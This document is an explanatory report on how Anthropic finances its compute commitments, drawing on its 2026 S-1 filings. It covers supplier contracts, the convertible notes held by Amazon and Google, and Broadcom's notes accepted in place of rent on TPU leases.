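# How Anthropic pays for computing power: convertible notes, Broadcom's backing and the limits of its credit

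## Anthropic's computing bill and the ways it can be paid

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models and sells access to them, mostly to businesses. Training the models and running them for customers takes compute: specialized chips, the data centers that house them, and the cloud services through which other companies rent out both. Anthropic owns little compute. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June it had also signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had yet to begin.

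These arrangements became public on 26 October 2026 with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company files this document with the US securities regulator before an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The main part of the document is the prospectus. Anthropic amended the filing three times in November, and the total it owes for compute rose between versions.

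### What Anthropic has promised to pay

At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $54.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments and about $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Six months later, the purchase commitments were $265.6 billion and the leases $321.4 billion. According to Global Data Center Hub, agreements that Anthropic signed or amended after June added roughly $245 billion.

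Anthropic left the overall total blank in its October filing, so readers have made their own estimates. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated roughly $800 billion (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). In Fortune, Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gave a range starting at $542 billion, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or up to $750 billion including chip leases. The estimates differ because they cover different sets of contracts. Some of these sets overlap, so adding up the published figures would not give the true total.

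On 2 November, Anthropic supplied the figure it had previously left blank, reporting commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Eight days later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put the total at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. This schedule is consistent with the length of Anthropic's power and data center agreements, some of which run 20 years, with fuel costs that Anthropic bears without a cap. Its chip leases with Broadcom run five years.

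The bill also rises after the first year, from $70.7 billion to an average of about $117 billion a year. The 39 months after that first year account for about $381 billion of the total to 2030.

Anthropic gives the amounts and exit terms of its four largest cloud contracts. The table combines the November figures from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) with the contract descriptions in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

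| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | After a serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | After a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | After such a breach by Microsoft, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
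| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Google, Amazon and Microsoft together account for $276.2 billion, about 31% of the $895.4 billion. Anthropic owes them these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. Its agreements with Google and Amazon include a true-up, which requires it to pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. Slower sales would therefore not reduce the bill, but late delivery would postpone it, because the cloud providers earn the money only as they deliver working capacity.

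Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, is the easiest for it to leave, but will also be the most expensive per month. Once SpaceXAI has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, the charge will be about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. The minimums owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft together average about $34 billion a year, by Sean's arithmetic. SpaceXAI can end the contract on the same notice as Anthropic, so this capacity is also the least secure.

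Several other commitments are harder to attribute to a particular supplier. Under a program it calls Anthropic Direct, the company leases chips itself and places them in dedicated data centers that partners build and run. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for further capacity on TPUs, Google's specialized AI chips, between 2028 and 2031. It leaves that estimate out of its table of obligations because the amount depends on pricing and on how much capacity arrives. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's filing with those of its partners and found about $11.6 billion committed to the cloud company Akamai. Only Akamai discloses this commitment, and Anthropic's prospectus does not mention the company.

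Anthropic classes $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total, a little under a quarter, as less firm, because either a party has the right to terminate the deal or the deal depends on a condition such as the supplier's own financing, facilities or permits. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the cloud company Nscale has promised only its best efforts to find financing, and that $34.9 billion of the commitment to another cloud company, Lambda, lapses if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility. These conditions would do little to reduce Anthropic's payments in the near term, since only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion it then expected to pay in the first 12 months was in this category.

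### What Anthropic has to pay with

Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was growing faster than its compute costs. In the first half of 2025, it spent roughly two dollars on compute for each dollar of revenue; a year later, as Zinner noted, it spent 55 cents. The third quarter of 2026 interrupted this trend, according to figures from Forlini, Cape Fear Advisors and Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

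| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure cost | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Compute cost per dollar of revenue | 48 cents | 58 cents |
| Operating result | profit of $974 million | loss of $567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic attributes the loss primarily to $5.0 billion of short-term compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching program. It rented the short-term compute because demand had outgrown its long-term capacity, and this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. Without the donation charges, the quarter would have shown an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The adjusted margin still fell, which Anthropic attributes mainly to the short-term compute.

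It does not name the seller. SpaceX reported $5.03 billion of third-quarter revenue from an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors noted that the sums closely match but did not equate them.

Anthropic has ample money for the year ahead. At the end of September it held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, and it could borrow another $14.8 billion under its credit lines. The total of $146.7 billion, which excludes any proceeds from the IPO, is about twice what falls due in the following 12 months. Most of this is investors' money. Anthropic has raised about $141 billion since it was founded and has spent little of it, as Mowshowitz observed, and it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

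Anthropic will need revenue growth to pay for the later years, because its cash and investments of $131.9 billion would cover only about 15% of all the commitments. If compute kept taking 58 cents of each revenue dollar, a bill of $117 billion a year would require annual revenue of about $200 billion, three times the third quarter's annual pace. Such growth is more plausible given that revenue was only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that revenue over the next four quarters would reach $193.6 billion if it kept growing at the third quarter's rate of 47% a quarter, but only $81.7 billion on the newsletter's slowdown path. There is already some sign of slowing, since quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter after rising by $6.8 billion in the second.

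Customers have promised Anthropic far less than it has promised its suppliers. About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn stressed. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had yet to earn.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that a company that orders too little compute loses customers to competitors, while one that orders too much may lack the revenue to pay for it. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. Outsiders cannot check that claim against its computing commitments because they do not know what revenue the scenario assumes.

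### Four ways to pay, and the terms that go with them

A company can meet a bill like this from its sales, by selling shares, by borrowing or by leasing. Anthropic uses all four.

Cash from sales is the simplest way to pay for computing power, since it gives nobody a claim on the company. In the third quarter, Anthropic had 42 cents of each revenue dollar left after compute costs, which had to cover staff, marketing and everything else. Selling shares brings in money that Anthropic never has to repay, but it leaves existing owners with a smaller part of the company. *Anthropic files S-1 paperwork for blockbuster AI IPO* (Dotson, 2026) mentions the May 2026 round, in which Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. The new investors received between 6% and 7% of the company.

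Borrowing leaves ownership unchanged, but the loan must be repaid on a set date however the business is doing. With a lease, someone else buys the chips or constructs the building, and Anthropic pays rent. Anthropic avoids the purchase price, but the owner has to raise the money and will want the rent to cover interest and a profit. Under US accounting rules, a tenant records a lease on its balance sheet only when the lease begins. The $321.4 billion of leases signed by June had not begun, so they did not yet count among Anthropic's liabilities.

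Some of the arrangements mix these methods. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can turn into shares on set terms. For example, someone might lend $100 with the right to convert it at $50 a share. If the shares rise to $80, the lender can convert the loan into two shares worth $160. If they fall to $30, the lender can ask for the $100 back instead. The borrower usually pays less interest in return for giving the lender this right.

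Anthropic's prospectus reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, which Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, traces to an accounting charge on its convertible notes. As Anthropic's shares gained value, so did the lenders' right to receive them, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss although it paid out no cash.

Interest need not be paid in cash either. With capitalized interest, the borrower adds the interest it owes to the debt, so $100 at 10% becomes $110 after one year and $121 after two. Anthropic has such an arrangement with Broadcom, the chip designer that develops TPUs with Google. Broadcom accepts notes instead of rent for its equipment (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

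The large chip leases work through a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists for a single transaction. It borrows money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the lenders. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, explains that putting the lease, the chips and the debt in one company lets lenders see exactly which payments and equipment back their loans. One such vehicle, AI XPV Platform, owns racks of TPUs that Anthropic rents.

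Some lenders to a vehicle take more risk than others. Suppose it borrows $100, of which $80 is senior debt and $20 is junior. Senior lenders are repaid first, and junior lenders charge more interest because they get only what is left. If Anthropic stopped paying before any debt was repaid, and the chips were sold for their residual value of $60, the senior lenders would recover $60 of their $80 and the junior lenders would recover nothing.

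A backstop is a promise by a third party, usually the chip supplier, to cover part of the lenders' loss. If the supplier in this example had promised the senior lenders up to $15, they would recover $75. The supplier puts up no money upfront and may never have to pay, but its promise makes the loan safer and therefore cheaper. In effect, the lenders have exchanged some of their exposure to Anthropic for exposure to the supplier.

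Credit ratings limit which investors can lend to a company. Rating agencies grade debt by how likely they think it is to be repaid. Grades of BBB- and above are investment grade, and grades of BB+ and below are high yield, or junk. Many insurers and pension funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade debt. Such a fund can buy a note rated BBB- but must turn down one rated BB+, a single step lower, however much interest it pays. A borrower that needs tens of billions of dollars and is rated below investment grade faces higher interest rates and, more seriously, has fewer possible lenders.

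### Fortune's case that the financing is precarious

In a Fortune analysis published on 4 November 2026, *Dario Amodei wants 'a country of geniuses in a data center'*, Wen Shao (2026) argues that reaching the powerful AI Amodei expects will require precarious financing, because Anthropic relies on the companies that sell it chips and cloud services to help pay for them. Broadcom, for example, has agreed to absorb part of the loss on a large chip lease if Anthropic defaults. Gil Luria of the investment bank D.A. Davidson told Shao that Broadcom has to offer such support or risk losing sales to Nvidia, which backs its own customers. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA warned that a backstop moves part of the risk to the supplier, and that TPUs are generally harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies can use them. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor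 at Columbia Business School, warned more broadly that weaker demand for AI could reduce the suppliers' sales and the value of their investments just as lenders called on their guarantees. Anthropic also relies on support from Amazon and Google, which are already spending more cash on their own AI projects than their operations bring in. Shao adds that analysts do not expect Anthropic to have access to investment-grade funding for long.

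Epoch AI was more optimistic in August. Investors had lent nearly $50 billion for data centers and chips that Anthropic planned when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year, and Epoch AI inferred that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute. Both views can be true, because Epoch AI found that lenders would supply the money, at least when larger companies backed part of it. Shao is concerned with what happens to those companies if the rent stops.

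### Timeline

- **November 2025:** Anthropic signs its compute agreement with Microsoft and announces a program of investment in US compute infrastructure.
- **March 2026:** Anthropic signs a hosting agreement and a financing agreement with Google. Its agreement to give Broadcom notes in place of rent takes effect on 31 March.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic and Amazon agree on more compute and more investment, the subject of Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026).
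- **May 2026:** Anthropic sells shares to private investors and makes the first of its deals with SpaceX.
- **June 2026:** The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone seek lenders for a vehicle that will lease TPUs to Anthropic, a sale that Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes while it was under way.
- **26 October 2026:** Anthropic files its prospectus. A second, larger chip lease with Broadcom's backing becomes public the same day.
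- **2 November 2026:** Anthropic amends the prospectus to add third-quarter results and the total of its commitments.
- **10 November 2026:** Anthropic files its second amendment, with a higher total.
- **17 November 2026:** Anthropic files a third amendment, Anthropic's *S-1/A-3*, ahead of the share sale it had planned for that week.

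## Amazon's and Google's convertible notes

Amazon began lending to Anthropic in 2023, well before Anthropic signed most of its large compute contracts. By the end of 2025, Amazon had put $8 billion into convertible notes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). It then exchanged some of the notes for preferred stock, a class of shares with special rights, and Fortune (2026) reported that this contributed to a large gain in Amazon's accounts for the first quarter of 2026. On 30 September, Amazon still held notes with $6.2 billion of principal, the sum lent and not yet repaid. Google had also invested through notes but had converted all of them into shares by then, and Cape Fear Advisors noted that Amazon held all the notes still outstanding.

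### How $6.2 billion became a claim on 1.84 billion shares

Each convertible note has a conversion price, the amount of debt the lender gives up for one share. Amazon's notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the loan, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). The $6.2 billion of notes converts into 1,840,444,962 shares, according to Anthropic's final prospectus, which Cape Fear Advisors analyzed in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (2026). The average conversion price is therefore about $3.37 a share. To reach that average, roughly $2.2 billion of the notes must convert at the lower price, into about 1.05 billion shares, and $4.0 billion at the higher price, into about 0.8 billion.

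Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November. The day before, it had expected a price between $70 and $78, the range in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Amazon has a claim to a fixed number of shares, so each extra dollar on the share price adds $1.84 billion to the claim's value.

At $83, Amazon's right as a lender to get its money back is worth almost nothing, because the shares would have to lose 96% of their value before $6.2 billion in cash was worth more than the stock. Amazon's notes are legally a loan, but their value rises and falls almost exactly with the shares.

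### Why most of the notes have not converted

The notes cap Amazon's stake at 12% of Anthropic's capitalization (Ehsan, 2026, *Amazon and Google Are Sitting on a $411 Billion Anthropic Windfall*). Amazon chose not to waive the cap, so at the offering its notes converted into only 292.8 million of a possible 1.84 billion shares. The notes for the other 1,547.7 million shares became rollover notes, which remain debt for now. At the end of each quarter, as many of these notes convert as the cap allows. Anthropic must repay in cash any that have not converted by maturity.

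The table values both parts at $74, the middle of the expected range, and at the final price of $83.

| | At $74 a share | At $83 a share |
|---|---|---|
| 292.8 million shares converted at the offering | $21.7 billion | $24.3 billion |
| 1,547.7 million shares due on the rollover notes | $114.5 billion | $128.5 billion |
| Amazon's whole claim | $136.2 billion | $152.8 billion |
| Value for each dollar of principal | $22.0 | $24.6 |

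Amazon also converted its preferred stock at the offering. It now owns 1,936.5 million shares, or 14.6% of those outstanding. Its stake is capped at 12%, but the cap probably applies to a wider count of shares. Amazon's holding would be 12% of about 16.1 billion shares, which is between the 13.2 billion outstanding and the 18.1 billion that Cape Fear Advisors reached by adding employee options, the rollover notes and other shares that Anthropic may yet issue. Without the cap, Amazon would own 23.6%.

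Anthropic creates room under the cap when it issues shares to others. This happened in the last days before the offering, when it decided to sell more stock than planned. Shares outstanding rose by about 130 million. Amazon's holding was 15.9 million shares larger than the figure Ehsan had given a week earlier, a difference equal to roughly 12% of that increase.

At that rate the rollover notes would take a very long time to convert. Amazon's current shares and those still due come to 3.48 billion, which would be 12% of 29 billion shares. To reach that total, Anthropic would have to add about 13 billion shares, an increase of 80%. Amazon could convert sooner by waiving the cap, or by selling some of its shares to make room under it. It may have to wait to sell, because lock-up agreements bar most existing holders from selling for up to 180 days, and certain large ones for up to 365.

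At anything near the current share price, Amazon would do far better to convert its remaining notes than to let them mature. At maturity it would receive about $5.2 billion in cash, assuming the remaining notes have the same average conversion price, instead of shares worth $128.5 billion. Anthropic's other shareholders can therefore expect nearly all of these shares to be issued eventually, though the 13.2 billion shares now outstanding don't include them.

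The rollover notes also protect Amazon if the share price collapses. They convert at the lowest of the fixed price, the offering price and a 10-day average of the market price. Amazon would receive more shares only if the market price fell below the fixed price.

### Why a higher share price makes Anthropic report a loss

Until the notes convert, Anthropic lists them among its debts at fair value, roughly what a buyer would pay for them on the day. Their fair value is far more than $6.2 billion because of the shares they convert into, and each increase counts as an expense.

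Investors in Anthropic's funding round of May and June 2026 paid $58.90 a share, adjusted for a ten-for-one share split in September. At that price, the shares due to Amazon were worth $108.4 billion. By 30 September, Anthropic valued the notes at $130.5 billion, or $70.91 a share, an increase of $22.1 billion. Anthropic's charge for the third quarter was $21.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic attributes the charge primarily to the notes, but it also covers some smaller items, including simple agreements for future equity (SAFEs), under which an investor pays now for shares to be issued later.

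| | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion | $33.2 billion |
| Net loss | $80.7 billion | $23.3 billion | $104.0 billion |
| Part of the loss due to fair-value changes | $72.4 billion | $21.9 billion | $94.3 billion |
| Net loss without them | $8.3 billion | $1.4 billion | $9.7 billion |

These revaluations accounted for about 91% of Anthropic's net loss over the nine months. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, also attributed most of the third-quarter loss to the notes.

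The charge measures a real cost to the other shareholders, although no cash leaves the company. Amazon will receive stock worth $152.8 billion in exchange for $6.2 billion of debt, and the other shareholders bear the difference by owning a smaller part of the company. The charge does not show whether Anthropic can pay its compute bills.

The offering has reduced the problem but not ended it. When a note converts, the debt leaves Anthropic's balance sheet and causes no more charges. The rollover notes stay on the balance sheet, and Anthropic will now revalue them against a market price every quarter. While all of them remain, each $1 rise in the share price will add about $1.5 billion to its reported loss. A $10 rise in one quarter would cause a $15.5 billion charge, nearly as much as Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A fall would produce a gain, so Anthropic could report a large profit in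 a quarter when investors had lost confidence in it. Its operating result, which excludes these revaluations, will be a better guide to the business.

Early in the fourth quarter, at $83, Amazon's claim is worth $22.3 billion more than Anthropic recorded at the end of September.

### How Amazon values the same notes

Amazon valued its notes at $146.2 billion on 30 September, $15.7 billion more than Anthropic did on the same day. Amazon's figure was equivalent to $79.44 a share, but it valued its Anthropic preferred stock at $56.40 a share. Cape Fear Advisors attributes the difference between those two share values to accounting methods. Amazon re-estimates the notes every quarter, taking expected share sales into account, but changes the value of the preferred stock only when a new transaction reveals a price. No such transaction of any size took place in the third quarter, so the preferred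 stock stayed near the price of the last funding round.

The disagreement between the two companies is harder to explain. Cape Fear Advisors points out that some difference is normal, since the fair value of a debt depends partly on the borrower's own credit, but finds no reason for one this large. In June, Amazon valued the notes at $97.9 billion, according to INDmoney, or about $53 a share. Subtracting the third-quarter charge from Anthropic's September figure suggests that Anthropic valued them at nearly $109 billion in June. Amazon's valuation thus went from about $11 billion below Anthropic's to almost $16 billion above it in three months. A lasting difference in method would not cause such a reversal. More likely, Amazon gave greater weight in September to the approaching IPO. The price of $83 was higher than either company's estimate, though Amazon's was much closer.

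Anthropic's charge reduces its net result, while Amazon records its gain on the notes in other comprehensive income, which affects a company's net worth but not its profit. Amazon's notes gained $48.3 billion in value in the third quarter, yet its profit fell to $20.7 billion from $21.2 billion a year earlier. Amazon (2026) attributed the fall primarily to the absence of a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic that had raised profit in the earlier quarter.

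Gains on the preferred stock did reach Amazon's profit. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon booked $16.8 billion before tax from its Anthropic holdings, most of it from revaluing them after a funding round. In the second quarter, it raised the value of the preferred stock by another $50.5 billion. Comparing only the two companies' profits would therefore miss most of Amazon's benefit from Anthropic's notes in the third quarter.

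### Amazon's remaining $15 billion

Anthropic received the cash from its old convertible notes years ago. The funding it can still draw on comes from agreements it made in 2026, which have more conditions.

In April, Amazon invested $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that Amazon invested at a valuation of $350 billion, while other investors were offering to buy at more than $800 billion. The discount was part of what Anthropic gave in exchange for the wider deal, which also covered up to five gigawatts of computing capacity. In May, Amazon invested $5 billion of the promised $20 billion in Anthropic's next funding round, leaving $15 billion.

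AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) sets out the terms from Amazon's quarterly reports. None of the money was available at the start. It becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers agreed quantities of computing capacity, so the loan grows along with the bill it helps to pay. Rijo reported that Anthropic blacked out the exact quantities in the contract it filed. If Amazon builds late, Anthropic receives both the capacity and the money late.

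The facility expires 30 months after Anthropic's IPO, around May 2029. Anthropic can draw the money by issuing new convertible notes or, now that it is public, ordinary shares within Amazon's ownership cap. Amazon has already reached that cap, and any shares it received for new money would take up room that the rollover notes need in order to convert. Notes are therefore more practical unless Amazon waives the cap or sells stock.

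Anthropic will give up a much smaller stake for the new money than it did for the old notes if the conversion price is close to the market price. At $83 a share, $15 billion would buy about 181 million shares, or 1.4% of the company. Several conversion prices are blacked out in the filed contracts, so outsiders cannot confirm that Amazon will pay that much per share.

### Google's revenue targets and its option to buy shares

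Google signed its note purchase agreement with Anthropic in March 2026. Google's parent company, Alphabet, committed up to $40 billion in all, according to Catenaa. Rijo found that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, which Anthropic has also kept secret.

Google appears to have paid about half of the $40 billion by the autumn. Alphabet reported a commitment of $20.0 billion to "a private company", which Cape Fear Advisors took to be Anthropic. This agrees with Ehsan's figure of $33.3 billion for Google's total investment, including $10 billion at the IPO. The remaining $23.3 billion is enough to cover $20 billion under the new agreement and Google's earlier, smaller investments.

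Google's revenue targets are a worse condition for Anthropic than Amazon's delivery milestones. Anthropic's minimum payments to the cloud companies do not fall with its revenue, so if it misses the targets, it will need more outside money just when Google is free to withhold its funding.

The agreement also gave Google an option to buy up to $10 billion of Anthropic's stock at the IPO price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) explains that any purchase would reduce the rest of Google's commitment by the same amount. Google used the option in full in November. Anthropic therefore received $10 billion without waiting to reach a target, but the amount it can still expect from Google fell from $20 billion to about $10 billion.

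Google has its own ownership cap of 14.99%. It owns 13.4% of the shares outstanding, and spending the last $10 billion at $83 a share would raise that to about 14.2%, still below the cap.

### What the $77 billion consists of

Before the IPO, Amazon, Google and Broadcom had together committed to buy another $77 billion of Anthropic's notes. Anthropic had drawn none of it by the end of September, when the only notes outstanding were Amazon's older notes, with $6.2 billion of principal.

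| Supplier | Undrawn before the IPO | Undrawn after it | What makes the money available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $15 billion | $15 billion | Amazon delivers agreed computing capacity |
| Google | $20 billion | $10 billion | Anthropic meets revenue targets |
| Broadcom | $42 billion | $42 billion | Anthropic owes rent on Broadcom's equipment |
| Total | $77 billion | $67 billion | |

The total overstates how much cash Anthropic can raise this way. Broadcom's $42 billion stands in for rent, so Anthropic never receives it as cash. Anthropic could receive the other $35 billion in cash before the IPO, and Google has since paid $10 billion of that by buying shares. The remaining $25 billion is less than 3% of the $900.9 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend. The conditions prevent Anthropic from drawing it all at once, but even if it could, the money would cover about four months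 of the payments due in the year to September 2027.

### What each side gains

Anthropic has not had to repay the $6.2 billion it raised through the early notes and almost certainly never will, but it must issue 1.84 billion shares in return. At the IPO price of $83, it could have raised the same sum by selling about 75 million. Judging the original terms by that price would be unfair, since nobody was offering it in 2023 or 2024, and Anthropic might not have reached it without the money. At the start of 2025, its annualized revenue was still only about $1 billion.

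Amazon took that risk, investing $18.0 billion in notes and preferred stock, or a little over $5 for each share it owns or is due. At $83 each, those shares are worth $289 billion. Google invested later and paid more, about $19 a share on average, for a holding worth $147 billion.

Both companies have also secured Anthropic as a customer. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon, six times what Amazon has invested in it. Amazon's cloud division made 39 cents of operating profit on each dollar of sales in the third quarter. At that margin, Amazon would make about $43 billion of profit on Anthropic's minimum spending, though a customer this large probably pays less than the usual price. Ehsan suggests valuing each company's stake in Anthropic together with its cloud business, because part of the money they invest comes back to them as cloud revenue.

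Anthropic also depends on Amazon and Google for sales. Marketplaces run by cloud providers, where businesses can buy Claude along with other cloud services, brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The same providers sell competing AI models. PitchBook (2026) warned before the filing that if Amazon or Google reduced its commitment after the IPO, this would hurt both Anthropic's sales and its ability to attract investors.

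Such a withdrawal is less likely because Amazon would lose heavily by damaging Anthropic and because Anthropic does not rely on one provider. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about 9% of Amazon's own market value in November. Anthropic (2026) said when it announced its May funding round that Claude is available on all three of the largest cloud platforms, and that Google and Broadcom had agreed to supply as much new capacity as Amazon.

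Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic carry no votes, so any influence they have over the company comes from their contracts. Both hold Class N stock, which has the same economic rights as the shares sold to the public but turns into voting stock only when the holder sells it to an outsider. Cape Fear Advisors noticed that outside investors will not find Amazon or Google, Anthropic's two largest investors, in the parts of the prospectus that list the company's main owners and its dealings with them, because those parts cover only holders of voting stock.

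## Broadcom's notes in place of rent

Broadcom's $42 billion commitment, the largest of the three undrawn commitments, comes from a Note Purchase Agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026 and covers rent on TPU equipment. Anthropic published the contract with its prospectus on 26 October. Reuters had described the arrangement from the prospectus more than three weeks earlier, in a story KSL published as *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*.

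### The computing capacity behind the lease

Six days after the note agreement took effect, Anthropic (2026) announced a deal with Google and Broadcom for next-generation TPUs that can draw several gigawatts of electricity, starting in 2027. Anthropic called this its most significant compute commitment to date. It cited the growth of its business, with revenue running at more than $30 billion a year, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. It did not mention in the announcement that Broadcom would accept notes for part of the rent.

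Broadcom gave the size of the deal in a securities filing the same day. It will supply about 3.5 gigawatts, on top of the one gigawatt Anthropic was already due to receive through Google's cloud in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. Google owns the TPU's design and software. Broadcom turns the design into a chip that a factory can produce and adds the networking links, power management and packaging. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC then makes the chips. Companies normally rent TPUs from Google's cloud, but in this deal Anthropic leases the equipment from Broadcom.

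Broadcom also disclosed that Anthropic's use of the new capacity depends on its "continued commercial performance", in Tom's Hardware's paraphrase. Broadcom could presumably hold back equipment if Anthropic's business weakened. Anthropic would then avoid some future rent, but it would probably still owe the full rent on equipment Broadcom had already delivered.

### How a note pays the rent

Rent on Anthropic's five-year TPU lease totals $125.2 billion, an average of $25 billion a year, or $6.3 billion a quarter. The notes could cover up to about a third of the total, leaving Anthropic to pay at least $83.2 billion in cash.

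An Anthropic subsidiary rents the equipment and owes Broadcom a fee every quarter. Anthropic can pay the fee by issuing Broadcom a note for the same amount. If the fee is $1 billion, Broadcom counts it as paid, no money changes hands, and Anthropic owes Broadcom $1 billion plus interest. The notes can only be used to pay this fee. Rijo quotes a clause under which "in no event shall any amount drawn on a Note be paid in cash."

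Broadcom is in effect giving Anthropic more time to pay. Anthropic cannot spend the credit on salaries or on its bills from Google and Amazon, but every dollar of rent it covers with a note frees a dollar of cash for those expenses.

Paying rent with notes would improve Anthropic's cash flow for the quarter and increase its debt by the same amount. It would not make Anthropic more profitable, because the rent is a cost however the company pays it. An investor who looked only at cash flow would get too favorable a picture.

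Anthropic does not need this credit yet. It held $131.9 billion before the IPO, and safe short-term investments earn much less than the interest Broadcom charges. The notes would be more useful later if revenue fell behind the compute bill and new investors were hard to find.

### What the interest adds to the debt

The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a Breach Period. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter. On a $1 billion note at 9%, the first quarter's interest is 2.25% of $1 billion, or $22.5 million, and the second quarter's is 2.25% of $1.0225 billion, or $23.0 million. After *n* quarters the debt is $1 billion × 1.0225ⁿ.

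The table shows a $1 billion note over five years, an assumed term chosen to match the length of the lease. The figures also assume that Anthropic does not repay the note early and that nobody converts it into shares.

| Years since issue | Debt at 9% | Debt at 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.09 billion | $1.14 billion |
| 2 | $1.19 billion | $1.29 billion |
| 3 | $1.31 billion | $1.47 billion |
| 4 | $1.43 billion | $1.67 billion |
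| 5 | $1.56 billion | $1.90 billion |

If Anthropic paid the 9% in cash each quarter, five years of interest would cost $450 million. Adding the interest to the principal instead raises the cost to about $561 million, all due at the end. The higher rate would add another $335 million. Each note's rate depends on when Anthropic issues it, so a breach would raise the interest on new notes but not on older ones.

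The cost of using the whole $42 billion depends on when Anthropic uses it. The next table assumes equal quarterly rent of $6.26 billion, 9% interest on the notes, and no repayment or conversion before the end of the fifth year. It also assumes that capitalized interest does not count toward the $42 billion limit.

| How Anthropic uses the notes | Interest by the end of year five | Total debt to Broadcom |
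|---|---|---|
| For all the rent from the start, until it reaches the limit | $18.2 billion | $60.2 billion |
| For about a third of the rent every quarter | $10.3 billion | $52.3 billion |
| For all the rent in roughly the last seven quarters | $2.8 billion | $44.8 billion |

Actual rent will probably start lower and rise as Broadcom delivers more equipment, which would delay some of the borrowing and reduce the interest. Even so, heavy early borrowing could add well over 10% to the cost of the lease.

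Anthropic would also be paying for some of the equipment after it stopped using it. If each note ran for five years, the note for the first quarter's rent would fall due just after the lease ended. By then the $6.3 billion of rent would have grown to a debt of $9.8 billion. Anthropic would have to repay it with revenue from newer chips, on which it would also owe rent.

### Broadcom's possible stake in Anthropic

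Like Amazon's notes, Broadcom's can convert into Anthropic shares. The size of any stake Broadcom receives would depend on the conversion price, which may be among the prices Anthropic blacked out.

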